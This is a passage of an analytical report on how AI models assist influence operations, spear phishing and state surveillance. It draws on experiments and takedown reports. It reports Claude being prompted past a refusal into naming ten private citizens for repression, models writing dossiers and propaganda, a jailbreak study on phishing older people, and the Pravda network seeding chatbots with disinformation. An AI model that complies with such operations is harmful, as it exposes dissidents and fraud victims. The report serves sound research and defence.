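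Hackenburg and Margetts suggest that the best arguments may appeal to most people, or that GPT-4 represented the views of, say, older Democrats only crudely. Better models could fix the second problem, and the GPT-4 of July 2023 is now very old. When critics warned against reading too much into the result, the two researchers agreed, writing in *Reply to Teeny and Matz* (2024) that they had never concluded that AI cannot improve personalisation. But Argyle, Busby and colleagues later got a similar result in *Testing theories of political persuasion using AI* (2025). In two studies on controversial American issues, they found that customised messages were not clearly more persuasive than a generic one.

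The main evidence on the other side comes from studies that tailored messages to personality instead of age or party. *The persuasive effects of political microtargeting* (Simchon, Edwards and Lewandowsky, 2024) reports four studies. The first two found that political ads worked better when they matched readers' personalities, and the other two showed that such ads can be generated and validated automatically at scale. Three more studies, in *Warning people that they are being microtargeted fails to eliminate persuasive advantage* (Carrella, Simchon and colleagues, 2025), found that the advantage persisted when readers saw a pop-up warning. The same three researchers worked on both papers, so independent teams still need to confirm the effect. For now, tailoring a written message seems likely to add little persuasion on most issues and some on a few. Personalisation in a live conversation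 may work differently.

These experiments don't test the choice of audience, because the researchers decided who took part and varied only the text. Suppose a message wins over 5% of undecided voters and nobody else. It would win over five people per thousand in a group where 10% are undecided, and 20 per thousand where 40% are. Tailoring the message to raise its success rate from 5% to 6% would win over one more person per thousand in the first group. Choosing the audience can therefore matter much more than tailoring the message, but a model adds to the risk only if it chooses better than the operator would from polls and past results.

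Choosing individual targets could also matter when only a few people make a decision. Changing one legislator's vote might affect the outcome more than slightly shifting the views of ten thousand readers. An operation that Anthropic linked to officials in the United Arab Emirates profiled 18 members of the European Parliament and prominent journalists. Anthropic could not confirm that any of the operation's material reached its intended recipients.

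### Personalised fraud

Fraudsters have long sent different messages to different victims. Spear phishing means sending a deceptive message written for a particular person, usually to get them to click a link or give up a password. Heiding, Lermen and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluating Large Language Models' Capability to Launch Fully Automated Spear Phishing Campaigns*, automated the whole process, from searching the web for information about each person to writing and sending the email. They recruited 101 people, mostly through universities, who expected marketing emails, and divided them into four groups:

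| Email | Written for | Share who clicked |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary phishing email | Anyone at a university | 12% |
| Written by human experts | The group as a whole | 54% |
| Researched and written by AI | Each person | 54% |
| The same, with human corrections | Each person | 56% |

The AI's profiles were accurate and useful in 88% of cases. In 8% it found the right person but little useful information, and in 4% it profiled the wrong person. Participants had given their affiliation and field when they signed up, which made them easier to profile. With about 25 people in a group, one click changes the click rate by four percentage points, so the gap between the last two rows is not meaningful. The journal version, *Evaluating Large Language Models' Ability to Automate Spear Phishing* (2026), gives the same click rates.

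In this experiment, a single email that human experts wrote for their whole group did as well as individually tailored ones. It offered research jobs to students from any discipline. Although people often cite the experiment as evidence of the power of individual tailoring, knowing the audience was enough, at least for an audience this uniform. Heiding and colleagues doubt that one email would work as well on a larger, more varied audience.

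The experiment is more informative about labour. When the researchers did the work by hand for four people, they took about 23 minutes to research each person and ten minutes to write each email, so research was about 70% of the work. By the labour formula, a model that instantly did only the research would make the operation 3.3 times as fast, compared with 1.4 times for a model that instantly did only the writing. Four people are a small sample, but the result contradicts the common assumption that writing takes most of the time. The AI did both tasks for about four cents per email.

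The largest successor is *A Large-Scale Study of Personalized Phishing using Large Language Models* by Czybik, Kouam and colleagues (2026). They sent test emails to 7,741 employees of the Technical University of Braunschweig in Germany as part of its security training. Starting with only an email address, the system searched the web for it, used small models running on local computers to condense the results into a profile, and wrote an email to match. About 10% of recipients clicked, compared with around 4% for two generic emails, one written by a person and one by a model. The click rate for the personalized emails was 2.4 times that of one generic email and 2.7 times that of the other.

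This comparison overstates what tailoring achieved. Most of the generic emails went to employees the system had found nothing about online, and these people seem less inclined to click. Czybik and colleagues also sent generic emails to 600 employees who had public information online, and nearly 6% of those who received one clicked. Tailoring raised the click rate to about 1.7 times that group's rate.

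The tailored emails were least effective on the employees with the longest profiles. Only about 6% of that third clicked, barely above the rate for generic emails, compared with more than 12% of employees with short or medium-length profiles. One possible reason is that the models lost or distorted details when they had a lot of material to summarise. The wording of the longest profiles had the least in common with the sources. People with a large public presence may also be more suspicious of strangers who write to them.

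The researchers also had an experienced colleague write tailored emails to 100 employees, with five minutes for research and two for writing. Using the same kind of information as the models, the colleague got 24% of recipients to click. Better models would presumably close some of this gap. BIFOLD's *AI Goes Phishing*, a press release from the Berlin institute behind the study, adds that the true danger may also be greater because the staff knew a test was coming and had received training. On the other hand, the university let the emails through its spam filter, which a criminal could not count on, and a fraud requires more than a click to succeed.

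The results suggest that choosing individual targets matters less when cheap fraud is automated. Skipping the employees with the longest profiles would have raised the click rate from about 10% to 12%, but the attacker would have lost nearly 70 victims. At three cents per email, the attacker had no reason to skip anyone. The human expert would have needed almost 390 hours to write to everyone who received an automated tailored email, and so would have had to choose whom to target.

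Selection matters more when each victim takes up a lot of the fraudster's time, or when some people are much easier to deceive or have much more to lose. In *Can AI Models be Jailbroken to Phish Elderly Victims?*, Heiding and Lermen (2025) sent AI-written phishing emails to 108 older volunteers, and 11% fell for them. The researchers chose this group themselves. The result can't be compared with the 54% from the earlier experiment because the participants and emails differed. Nobody seems to have run the experiment that would settle this, in which a model and a fraudster each choose victims from the same population.

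### Choosing people to watch or punish

In Iran, an organisation that Anthropic links to the domestic security forces had Claude analyse the connections between social media accounts. The analysis identified 39 opposition and diaspora accounts to monitor. Anthropic puts the number of posts at hundreds of thousands in its overview and at 155,216 in its detailed account. Even at the lower figure, one person reading each post for ten seconds would need about 430 hours, or nearly 11 working weeks.

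The unit clearly saved time, but it is uncertain whether it found anyone new. Security officers probably knew the most prominent accounts already, and analysts could map social networks with software long before language models existed. AI would help most with finding obscure people whom no officer would have had time to notice. Being listed may soon lead to real consequences for them. The organisation claimed to have profiled 6,388 Iranians in one year, and the case-management system it used gave each person a file with fields for beliefs and criminal record next to a tab called "action".

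AI can let a small staff profile many people. A Chinese unit that gathers intelligence on religious groups once had many teams of analysts. Anthropic reports that it has shrunk to a single office, which uses an AI assistant to produce thousands of investigations a month. One operator ran four workstreams at once, using Claude to turn sources in several languages into dossiers on Catholic cardinals, leaders of Taiwan's Presbyterian Church, Tibetan Buddhists and Falun Gong practitioners. The templates required an entry on each target's exploitable weaknesses.

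The targets matched the priorities of China's religious-affairs authorities so closely that officials had presumably chosen the groups beforehand. If so, Claude was mostly carrying out a delegated task, but its work still affected who became a target. An office that can produce only 20 dossiers a month will use them on cardinals, but if it can produce thousands, it will also research private citizens, some of whom were among the targets here. As with phishing, operators no longer have to be selective when researching each target takes little effort.

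A Chinese police academy student came closer to delegating the choice of whom to harm. Claude refused to write a weekly report on "stability maintenance", the party-state's term for suppressing unrest. After further prompting, it produced guidance that named ten private citizens for what the authorities call "control". The guidance grouped people by the measures to be used against them, such as stopping them from filing petitions, summoning them for coercive questioning, and watching their movements and communications.

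These cases support the view that choosing individuals adds more to repression than tailoring adds to mass persuasion. In the four-factor risk equation, tailoring raises the chance of success, though the experiments suggest the increase is modest at best. Choosing whom to summon or arrest mainly affects the harm per success, and choosing even one person can lead to severe harm. A serious objection is that police states found dissidents without AI. A model adds little where officers already know whom they want, or where the person lives abroad and is out of their reach. It adds most where a shortage of analysts had protected people. In the cyber operations that Anthropic describes, where many victims are interchangeable, the operators have so far mostly chosen targets themselves, even though handing over the choice would save labour.

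### False positives

A model that searches a whole population for a few people will mostly flag the wrong ones, even if it is very accurate. Suppose a security service screens a million people for 100 protest organisers, and its model classifies 99% of the organisers and 99% of everyone else correctly. It flags 99 organisers and 9,999 other people, so about 99 out of every 100 people flagged are not organisers.

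A consultant used Claude to build a platform for Mali's state intelligence service that monitors about 25 million SIM cards and, among other things, infers secret meetings. If it raised one false alarm per thousand cards, it would produce 25,000 suspects. The platform can also have a language model write a dossier on any phone number. The consultant removed the warrant requirement from that component, so courts lost the chance to notice that the police had the wrong person.

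Geedge Networks, a Chinese company that sells internet censorship and monitoring technology, also wanted to predict what "harmful" individuals would do next. Its leaked documents, which Benson and Goldstein analysed, include plans for language models that would combine data on people's locations, browsing and social ties. A shortage of advanced chips seems to have slowed the work by 2024, and it is unclear how well the predictions work. Benson and Goldstein argue that even an inaccurate system would strengthen repression, because it would lead the state to target harmless people and make everyone else afraid.

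Operators differ widely in how much they lose from targeting mistakes. A fraudster who profiles the wrong person wastes three cents and may miss a victim, and a propagandist who misjudges a reader is less persuasive, so both benefit from a more accurate model. A security service that summons the wrong person loses very little and may even benefit from the fear this spreads. Uplift includes the harm to people targeted by mistake, so a model can greatly increase repression even if it isn't good at finding dissidents.

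## Generating content

The Tarnbridge consultant can have a model write up the retired driver's complaint, or he can have the model find both an argument and someone to make it. In almost all the published cases, people decided for themselves what to say and used the model only to write it.

In a typical case, the Kenyan operator exposed by OpenAI's tip supplied the topic, talking points and hashtags, and Claude turned them into batches of exactly 50 posts meant to look like spontaneous comments. Many praised the energy minister for stopping a rise in electricity prices, while others claimed the opposition was falling apart. Anthropic found that the operator had used the same template, word for word, to advertise retail brands.

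The man in Bangladesh whose script ordered fixed batches of fake news left more to the model. He asked for stories "hot and aggressive" enough for rural viewers with limited literacy, and Claude apparently made up the accusations. It wrote at least 300 false stories and 1,500 headlines in about 100 batches. A network that Anthropic connects to the Mojahedin-e Khalq, an Iranian exile group, delegated even more. It put doctrine, approved sources and banned words in files for a shared agent, so the agent could keep producing content without a person directing each session, though a committee still reviewed the material.

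Operators have little reason to let a model choose the message. A talking point takes a minute to write down, and it is usually what the client is paying for. Delegating that choice would add to the risk mainly if the model chose better messages than a person would, and nobody seems to have measured that in a real operation.

### Cost, volume and languages

Musser's estimates showed how much cheaper writing could become. The increase in how much operators can publish is harder to estimate because the old baselines are poor. *Large language models can consistently generate high-quality content for election disinformation operations* describes the Internet Research Agency, the Russian troll farm active in the 2016 US election, as publishing almost 1,000 pieces a week with a team of 400. That is two or three pieces per person per week, far below the 5 to 25 posts an hour in Musser's sources,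 so the two figures must count different things.

AI offers a clearer advantage in producing content in many languages. LKM Company, a French advertising agency, used Claude to fill about 70 invented news sites with at least 8,913 articles in about 20 languages. Anthropic found that the agency targeted the United States, Brazil, France and the Democratic Republic of Congo, among other places, and adjusted its political positions to suit its clients. Claude sometimes rewrote the same news story in opposite political directions for different audiences. Before language models, such an agency would have needed writers for every market.

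### A propaganda site before and after AI

The best evidence of what a model adds to a real operation comes from DC Weekly, a website that posed as an American news outlet but belonged to a Russian influence operation. In *Generative propaganda*, Wack, Ehrett and colleagues (2025) compared the site before and after it adopted AI, treating the change as a natural experiment. Until 20 September 2023, DC Weekly copied articles from other outlets, mostly the Russian state broadcaster RT and the partisan American site The Gateway Pundit, and altered little except the outlet's name. From then on, it used OpenAI's GPT-3 to rewrite articles, many of them from Fox News. The researchers could date the switch partly because the model's remarks appeared in the published text.

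The researchers collected 22,889 articles from April to November 2023. After the switch, the site published 2.4 times as many articles a day. Its output had slowed in the two months before the switch, so they used its busier earlier period for the comparison to avoid exaggerating the effect.

The articles also seemed to cover more subjects. Wack and colleagues used software to sort the text into 28 topics and estimate the mix in each article. Their diversity score rose from 0.29 to 0.45, and it rose whatever number of topics they chose. But the score is an average of each article's score, so it measures how many topics a typical article mixes. A site that covered many subjects, each in its own article, could score zero. The change of sources is better evidence of breadth. When DC Weekly could only copy, it depended on outlets that already had the desired slant, whereas a model could add that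 slant to a mainstream report or translate a Russian one. Guns and crime also came up more often, even after the researchers allowed for coverage of the wars in Ukraine and Israel.

To test how persuasive the site's articles were, researchers surveyed 880 American adults, using ten articles about the war in Ukraine from before the site switched to AI and ten from after. Both sets substantially raised agreement with the articles' main claims. The AI articles were slightly less persuasive, though the difference could be due to chance, and readers found the site equally credible.

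This experiment compares AI with copying, which already cost almost nothing. DC Weekly averaged about 650 articles a week over the eight months studied, and for most of that time it used no model. The result is therefore little evidence about savings on wages. The operator gained text that no longer matched its source and could carry any slant, with no measurable loss of persuasiveness, even though professional writers had produced the earlier articles. Wack and colleagues also caution that other things inside the operation may have changed at the same time.

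AI may also have made some editorial decisions. Leaked notes show that a model scored source articles for importance, giving 75 to a Fox News report on alleged abuses at the US tax authority. The site may have published the highest-scoring articles automatically, or an editor may have treated the scores as advice. But the rewritten news probably served mostly to make DC Weekly look real. The operation succeeded with more than a dozen invented stories, such as one about Ukraine's president buying luxury yachts, which tens of thousands of social media users and some members of Congress repeated. Nothing in the study suggests that a model chose which false stories to plant.

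### Keeping a persona consistent

A persona has to sound like the same person in every post, and keeping that up is tedious for someone running 30 accounts. *AI Propaganda factories with language models* (Olejnik, 2025) tested whether models small enough to run on a good home computer can keep a persona consistent. Olejnik gave three open-weight models and the one built into Google's Chrome browser eight personas each, defined by ideology, style, tone and stance. One was far right, aggressive and sarcastic. Each model replied in each persona to 180 posts from ChangeMyView, a Reddit forum where people invite others to argue with them, and to the comment on each post that had changed the poster's mind. None of the 11,520 replies was a refusal.

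One of the four models graded all the replies. On a scale of 1 to 5, the median score for matching the persona's style, tone and stance was between 4.1 and 4.3. A separate ideology score gave 60% of the weight to the position taken, 30% to how forcefully the reply expressed it and 10% to telltale themes. This score varied by about 6% around its average for a typical persona, but by 23% for one. The persona description mattered more than the choice of model.

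The models became more extreme when they answered a counterargument. The share of strongly ideological replies from the far-left and far-right personas rose from 42–64%, depending on the model, to 69–85%. The ideology score also rose, but forceful language raises that score, so part of the increase may only mean that the replies became more heated.

Olejnik suggests that such steadiness could expose a persona, because an account whose views and manner hardly vary from one subject to the next may be automated. The idea is plausible but untested, because he did not grade human commenters in the same way. A committed partisan can also be very predictable, and an operator could instruct the model to vary its manner.

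His conclusion that fully automated influence operations are already feasible goes beyond what his experiment tested. The models wrote single replies in English, often missing the target length of about 300 characters, and nobody posted or read them. Playing a character for one reply is much easier than keeping the character's personal details consistent for six months.

### More content, often bad

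Real operations produce worse content than the writing ability of small models would suggest. *Cheap Tricks* (Sadek and Fulde-Hardy, 2025) reviewed nine operations for Graphika, a company that investigates online networks. Operators had handed the creation of content and personas to AI and were producing more, faster. The quality was still low, with poor grammar, watermarks on AI-made profile pictures and video presenters whose lips did not match their words. One network used AI summaries to disguise articles from China's state broadcaster CGTN but left the broadcaster's logo on some of the pictures.

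DC Weekly's readers noticed no such drop in quality, but they were reading ordinary text, while Graphika's analysts looked at whole campaigns, including video and images. Any attentive editor would have caught many of the faults the analysts list, so the operators may have stopped checking once content became easy to produce. Careful operations are also less likely to end up in a review like Graphika's, and image and video models have improved since November 2025.

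The operations in the 2026 takedown reports mostly lacked readers, a problem better writing would not have solved. OpenAI's *PRC-linked influence operations are targeting AI debates in the US* (2026) describes one operation run by people who probably worked for a private Chinese technology company with provincial governments as clients. Posing as Americans, they had ChatGPT write comments and make images blaming AI data centres for higher electricity bills. Fake accounts posted these on X beside links to real news stories, and most of the posts OpenAI found drew little or no response.

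| Operation | What the model produced | What people decided | Breakout category |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kenyan posts | Batches of 50 posts | Topic, talking points, hashtags | One |
| Data-centre campaign | Short comments and images | Theme and framing | One |
| French agency | 8,913 articles in about 20 languages | Audiences and political slant | Two |
| Bangladeshi fake news | 1,500 headlines, 300 stories, 1,500 image prompts | Party, opponents, tone, format | Three, though arguably Two |

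The French agency's output was by far the largest, but Anthropic found no sign that it spread beyond the agency's own sites and accounts. Anthropic stopped the operation early, and the content might have reached readers if the operation had continued.

### Whether content was ever scarce

Simon and Altay (2025) argue in *Don't Panic (Yet)* that the supply of content was never the main limit on misinformation's influence. To affect an election, a false story has to reach people, hold their attention and persuade them. Attention is limited, and the internet already contains far more bad content than anyone reads. Extra supply therefore matters only if people want more falsehoods than they can find. Studies suggest that they don't, because a small group of people who go looking for misinformation consume most of it.

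Simon and Altay also doubt that higher quality would make false content much more effective. A photograph with a false caption is enough to convince someone who wants to believe it, and people judge a story more by its source than by its production quality. They will trust a blurry phone video from the BBC more than a flawless one from a stranger.

DC Weekly's history supports their argument, since the site had plenty of articles before it had a model, and so do the low ratings in the table. But the argument concerns elections in broadly democratic countries, where voters have news outlets they trust and more to read than they have time for. They accept that AI content could have a stronger effect where little else circulates, although they see no reason why it would have more effect than authentic content even there. The argument is also about human readers, but some content now has an effect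 only after a machine has read it.

### Small languages

A few thousand articles are a negligible share of the web in English, but may not be in a language with few web pages. If the French agency had published all its 8,913 articles in a language with 100,000 web pages, they would then have made up about 8% of the pages in that language.

A few publishers can supply a large share of the web text available in some languages. In *The World as Viewed by 136 Countries*, Li, Haider and colleagues (2026) searched FineWeb, a public collection of web text for training language models, for articles from state media. Their broad definition of state media includes independent public broadcasters such as the BBC. These outlets supplied 17.8% of all pages in Uyghur and 7.8% in Belarusian, compared with 1.0% in Russian and 0.2% in Chinese. Nearly 60% of the Uyghur and Belarusian state media pages came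 from outlets under government control.

The figures show how little text it takes to dominate a small language, but people could have written all these articles. Nobody seems to have documented an influence operation that flooded a small language with machine-written text. Credible publishers can also worsen the imbalance by blocking the programs that collect text for AI companies. In English, government-controlled outlets' share of state media pages rose from 39% in 2013 to 93% in 2025, and Li and colleagues attribute the last sharp rise to such blocking by independent publishers.

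Such imbalances affect what models tell their users. *State Media Control Influences Large Language Models* (Waight, Yang and colleagues, 2026) combined an analysis of training data with training experiments and tests of commercial models, and found that models were more favourable to governments in the languages of countries with less press freedom. That comparison is only a correlation, but Li and colleagues note that it is consistent with the training experiments, in which further training on Chinese state-coordinated media made models more favourable to China's government. Governments that already control their media could therefore shape a model's answers without running a covert operation.

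### Writing for chatbots

About 42% of American adults use chatbots to search for information, according to The Cipher Brief's *AI Summaries Are Susceptible to Manipulation*. Propaganda can get into the answers through a model's training data, where it competes with everything else on the subject. A chatbot can also find propaganda during a live web search and summarise it, so the propagandist doesn't have to wait for developers to train a new model.

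The best-known suspect is the Pravda network, a group of pro-Russian websites. It published over 3.6 million articles in 2024, according to *TildeOpen LLM* (2026), whose developers filter Russian propaganda out of their training data. Meduza's *Russian disinformation network flooded training data to manipulate Western AI chatbots* (2025) reports that NewsGuard, a company that tracks misinformation, concluded that the network targets chatbots rather than human readers. The network mostly republishes Russian state media and similar sources, so here too most of the volume came from copying. NewsGuard found that leading chatbots repeated the network's false claims in about a third of their answers.

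*LLMs grooming or data voids?*, an academic test of four chatbots in April 2025, found much less disinformation than NewsGuard had. Of 416 answers to questions about Russian disinformation, 5% supported the false claim and 8% cited a Pravda site, usually with a warning that the claim was unverified or disputed. Almost all the citations were in answers to very specific questions that mainstream outlets had not covered. The researchers blame "data voids", subjects with little reliable information, and criticise NewsGuard for using obscure questions and for counting answers that flagged a claim as false.

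Yet the two explanations are compatible. A propagandist who invents a detailed story about a laboratory in Armenia creates a data void, because no reputable outlet will have written about an event that never happened. Until someone debunks the story, a chatbot that searches for it will mostly find the propagandist's version.

The think tank Demos tested this more directly in 2026. Its researchers took 50 lurid claims from ten articles by a fake human rights group, founded by the late head of the Wagner mercenary company, and asked five models about them in three languages (Nilsson-Julien, 2026, *AI chatbots citing Russian propaganda sourced from EU-sanctioned outlet*). The models gave 3,000 answers, according to *AI Manipulation*, a page about the study. In 16.6% of them, the model endorsed a claim, repeated it uncritically or treated it as a legitimate part of the debate. In 52%, it rejected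 or debunked the claim in some way. Several of the models were small or old, and OpenAI said it had since retired its tested model. The 16.6% rate also applies only to questions about these particular claims, which few people would raise unprompted.

Broader counts are less informative. FDD (2026), a think tank report, found that chatbots cited "state-aligned propaganda" in 57% of answers to about 180 questions on three international conflicts. But the report counted Al Jazeera as propaganda, and a chatbot may cite a source without adopting its view.

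Seeding chatbots is therefore an exception to Simon and Altay's argument, but a poor example of harm from volume. Ten articles were enough to produce the Demos result, which suggests that choosing a subject nobody else covers matters more than writing a lot. An operation without human readers may also still do harm if chatbots use its articles. The French agency designed its articles to raise its sites in search rankings, and chatbots often rely on search engines. There is no evidence that any chatbot quoted those sites, but neither the Breakout Scale nor a count of likes would have shown it if one had.

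### What a better model still adds

An operator who has never used AI gains a good deal from a model that writes, especially in foreign languages. A new model helps much less if the operator could use a free one instead, and even early models could write adequately. Goldstein, Chao and colleagues (2024) found in *How persuasive is AI-generated propaganda?* that GPT-3, with some human editing, could under certain conditions match the persuasiveness of real foreign propaganda. Olejnik's small models can write political replies on home hardware. In the invented 100-hour operation, doubling the speed of a model that already writes 20 times as fast as a person would save only another hour and a quarter a week.

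Operators still use the big companies' models. OpenAI doesn't know why the data-centre campaign relied on ChatGPT when the Chinese strategy it had described in February 2026 favours locally run Chinese open-weight models. Convenience may be part of the reason. The same accounts also had ChatGPT format lists of usernames and write code to automate logins, so it was useful to them for more than writing content.

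Refusals are another difference. ChatGPT would not write inflammatory attacks on Li Ying, a Chinese dissident, and Claude would not name real people as militants for the Russian operation in the Central African Republic. The operator of that campaign switched to quoting anonymous sources. An open-weight model with weaker safeguards might have complied. Olejnik's lack of refusals doesn't show that it would have, because arguing about politics on Reddit is a milder request than defaming someone. Companies whose models refuse such requests can therefore still protect some individual targets, even if they can no longer prevent anyone from obtaining competent propaganda text.

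## Getting content in front of people

Once the retired tram driver's letter exists, the Tarnbridge consultant has two ways to get people to read it. He can post it from accounts he controls and have his other invented residents like it, share it and agree with it. Or he can persuade someone whom residents already trust, such as the editor of the local paper, to pass it on. The first route needs accounts, while the second needs a real person to say yes. A model could make decisions on either route:

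| Decision | False accounts | Borrowed credibility |
|---|---|---|
| Where to go | Which groups the personas join | Which outlet, institution or person to approach |
| When to act | The hour at which each persona posts, likes or shares | The moment when an editor might want the story |
| Who speaks | Which persona makes which point | Whose name goes on the article |
| How to respond | Whose comments to answer | What to tell an editor who asks questions, or whom to hire |

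In a Michigan Public story (2024), OpenAI's Nimmo said that AI helped propagandists produce more content and translate it better, but did not solve their main problem, distribution. The five operations that OpenAI exposed that month had not gained significantly larger audiences by using its models. Those models are now very old, so the claim needs testing against newer operations.

### Networks of false accounts

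The clearest case of a model making distribution decisions is an influence-for-hire network that Anthropic reported on in spring 2025. Besides giving Claude tasks, the network's operators had it decide when more than 100 personas should like, share or comment. Each like hardly mattered, but together these choices determined whom the network engaged with. None of the content went viral.

The operators probably had prior experience. OpenAI linked an operation that Anthropic had exposed that year, apparently this one, to the actor behind "A2Z", a campaign OpenAI had disrupted in 2024. The lack of viral posts doesn't prove that the network failed, because a client may want a steady presence in a few communities even if it draws few views.

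A simple formula helps explain why good decisions about liking and sharing may not produce much reach. Suppose that *S* people see a post first, and that each reader brings in *R* more readers on average by passing it on. As long as *R* is below 1:

total readers = S / (1 − R)

If 1,000 people see the post first and *R* is 0.2, it reaches 1,250 people in total. An operator with twice as many personas might double the number of first readers, raising the total to 2,500. But if readers found the post credible enough to raise *R* to 0.9, it would reach 10,000 people from the original 1,000. If *R* is 1 or above, the post keeps spreading until it runs out of new people, which is roughly what going viral means.

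Fake accounts mainly add to a post's initial readers. They can also raise *R* indirectly, since platforms show popular posts to more people and readers may trust what others seem to like. The post will still stop spreading if real readers don't share it.

The network also needs accounts that people will listen to, which a model can't supply by timing posts perfectly. Criminals have automated part of this work. Anthropic describes a Russian-speaking group whose bots signed up for exchanges and marketplaces, passed the identity checks and stored the verified accounts for later use. A persona in a parents' group also needs a history and some connection to the town, because other members expect them.

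### Manufactured consensus

A network could do harm without going viral by making a minority opinion look like the majority's. Schroeder, Cha and colleagues (2025) call this "synthetic consensus" in *How malicious AI swarms can threaten democracy*. They expect it to come from swarms, which they define as groups of AI agents that have lasting identities and memories and pursue a shared goal while varying what they write. The agents also adapt to people's reactions, need little human oversight and can work across platforms.

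The for-hire network had some of these features, but much of the argument is a forecast, as Schroeder and colleagues acknowledge. Its steps have very different support:

| Step | Basis |
|---|---|
| Models write persuasive text | Evidence, including laboratory studies in which models shifted deep-seated beliefs |
| Agents map a social network and win followers in its communities | Presented as a current ability with research behind it, but not as a documented operation |
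| One operator runs thousands of coordinated personas | Forecast |
| The personas make an opinion look widely shared | Forecast for swarms, though simpler bots already repeat messages for this purpose |
| People move towards the apparent majority | General claim about people, not a test of swarms |
| Trust in elections, courts and other institutions falls | Forecast, conditional on how platforms and governments respond |

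The number of personas needed for the fourth step depends on the size of the community. Suppose a group has *N* regular commenters, and a share *p* of them, less than half, already favour the operator's position. The personas create an apparent majority once their number exceeds *N*(1 − 2*p*). In a Tarnbridge group with 20 regular commenters, six of whom want buses, nine personas are enough. With 20,000 commenters and the same split, the consultant would need more than 8,000. At that split, a network of 100 personas could create an apparent majority in a group of slightly under 250 regular commenters, if all 100 joined it and nobody asked who the newcomers were.

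This suggests that false accounts are most dangerous in small communities, where a person could also run nine personas by hand. A model would make the most difference by running them in hundreds of groups at once, with different arguments in each and an account always available to reply.

Schroeder and colleagues use the Internet Research Agency's 2016 Twitter campaign to show the limits of human labour. Only 1% of users saw 70% of its content, and it had no detectable effect on opinions or turnout. They don't call the campaign a complete failure, because the agency also wanted to spread doubt and distrust, but they argue that AI can help overcome the limits it faced on cost, pace and experimentation. However, the concentration of readers suggests that AI would have helped only by finding other people or giving existing readers a reason to share, since posting ten times as much to the same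 1% would have reached the same audience.

Successful swarms could also make false accounts with unknown personas less useful. Schroeder and colleagues expect that if AI-written posts fill people's feeds, users and ranking systems may rely more on fame, follower counts and verification. They also expect that some readers may return to professional journalism. A real outlet's name would then be more useful to a propagandist.

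### Seven journalists who did not exist

*Disrupting AI-enabled “false front” operations*, which OpenAI published on 8 October 2026, describes two operations that borrowed credibility. The Iranian one, which OpenAI calls Bogus Bylines, is especially useful because the same people tried both routes.

*OpenAI says it disrupted Russian and Iranian influence ops that used ChatGPT* (Antoniuk, 2026) describes operators who invented seven journalists and pitched articles about the US-Iran conflict to online publications. They used ChatGPT to improve the articles and help prepare the pitches. OpenAI found nearly 100 articles in about a dozen outlets, dating from July 2025 to October 2026. That is roughly one article per byline per month, which one or two people could manage. The operators also had ChatGPT write batches of comments in English and Persian, but these got few likes, views or replies.

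Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Bans Russian and Iranian ChatGPT Accounts Behind "False Front" Influence Operations* (2026) reports that OpenAI put the articles in Category Four and the comments in Category Two. The same operators, using the same AI provider, got their content further through publications than through social media accounts. This isn't a controlled comparison, since long articles and short comments differ in more than how they were distributed, but it is better evidence than a comparison of two unrelated campaigns.

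The ratings may exaggerate the difference, though. On the Breakout Scale, an operation reaches Category Four if mainstream media carry its content uncritically, however few people read it. Most of the outlets here were small or medium-sized. One had nearly two million Facebook followers, but the articles often drew few comments or reactions, according to Johnson (2026), in *OpenAI says Iran, Russia used AI journalists, think tanks to influence Western media*. At least one placement, a persona's post in the community section of the American site Daily Kos, didn't need an editor's approval because staff don't review posts there before publication.

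The model's writing may have helped a lot where editors had to approve an article. Darren Linvill, who studies influence operations at Clemson University, told NPR that AI helped the Iranians produce language authentic enough for legitimate outlets to publish. The argument that content was never scarce is therefore weaker for articles, which editors can reject for clumsy writing, than for comments, which anyone can post. Suppose editors accept one in 50 badly written pitches and one in ten good ones. A model that improves the writing would then get five times as many articles published from the same number of pitches, without making any decisions about distribution.

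The published accounts describe ChatGPT helping to write pitches, but not choosing whom to pitch to. This suggests that the operators delegated tasks to it, while people still made the main distribution decisions.

### An education office, a recording and a research centre

The Russian operation, Dark Clark, is the first that OpenAI has placed in Category Five. It mostly tried to damage Ukraine's reputation in Latin America, and some of its work concerned politics in Argentina and Bolivia. According to Bot Mutiny, the operators mainly used ChatGPT to write internal reports to an unknown superior. In most cases, OpenAI did not see them using its models to create campaign content.

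The incident that spread furthest involved schools in Peru. The operators claimed that in May 2026 they posed as Lima's regional education office and emailed schools, telling them to hold events about Ukraine featuring Stepan Bandera, a Ukrainian nationalist whose memory divides Ukrainians and Poles. According to the operators' reports, described in *OpenAI Disrupts Another Russian Influence Operation With Possible Links to Prigozhin’s Network* (Lautman, 2026), some schools complied and sent back photographs. OpenAI confirmed that matching stories appeared in the Peruvian and Polish press, and some included a reaction from a Polish member of the European Parliament. The scale requires this kind of amplification for Category Five.

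The content spread because each group trusted its source. Schools trusted an email that appeared to come from their own authority, and newspapers reported on the real events that the schools held. An operator had to know that schools would obey such an email and that Bandera's name would cause anger in Poland. None of the published accounts attributes the decisions to target schools and use Bandera's name to ChatGPT.

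The model contributed more directly to other parts of the campaign. Antoniuk reports that the operators had ChatGPT forge documents that looked like leaks and write scripts for fake audio, and that some of this material appeared online. Some of the claims spread far enough that fact-checkers examined them and officials denied them. During anti-government protests in Bolivia in May, for example, the group released a fake recording of a state water company employee. Johnson writes that the speaker claimed the government was about to declare a state of emergency and cut off La Paz's water supply. The government publicly denied the claim.

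Dark Clark is named after "Mia Clark", the persona through which the operators appear to have run the Social Research Center. The centre presented itself as a research platform on the Indian diaspora in Latin America and the region's relations with India. As Mia Clark, the operators hired, paid and directed researchers. OpenAI believes the employees did not know they were working for Russians. OpenAI inferred that the operators controlled the centre, rather than just observing it, partly from reports in which they discussed wages, hiring and dismissals.

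The centre published more than 60 articles, many of them original research by its staff. OpenAI called it the most complex front identity it had disrupted, but how much the centre contributed to the high rating is unclear. The school hoax and the fake recordings drew a documented public response, and neither seems to have needed a research centre. The operators may have been building the centre's reputation for later use.

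The operators also took credit for events they had nothing to do with. Lautman adds that they took credit for a false story about Argentina's president buying Cartier collars for his dogs. Investigators had previously connected that story to Politology, a Russian influence network that grew out of the Wagner group. OpenAI could not determine whether Politology and Dark Clark were the same organisation. The news stories about the Peruvian schools are therefore stronger evidence than the operators' account of how they arranged those stories.

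### Claiming support that nobody gave

Some operations use people's reputations without their knowledge. The International Burke Institute, which OpenAI exposed in August 2026, was a supposed think tank in Israel that Russian operators promoted online. Its website claimed Francis Fukuyama and Noam Chomsky among its experts and had a "sovereignty index" that favoured Russia. OpenAI checked 36 articles linked to the institute's experts and found that 34 came from elsewhere on the internet. One article, about migration, carried the name of an Australian professor of food science.

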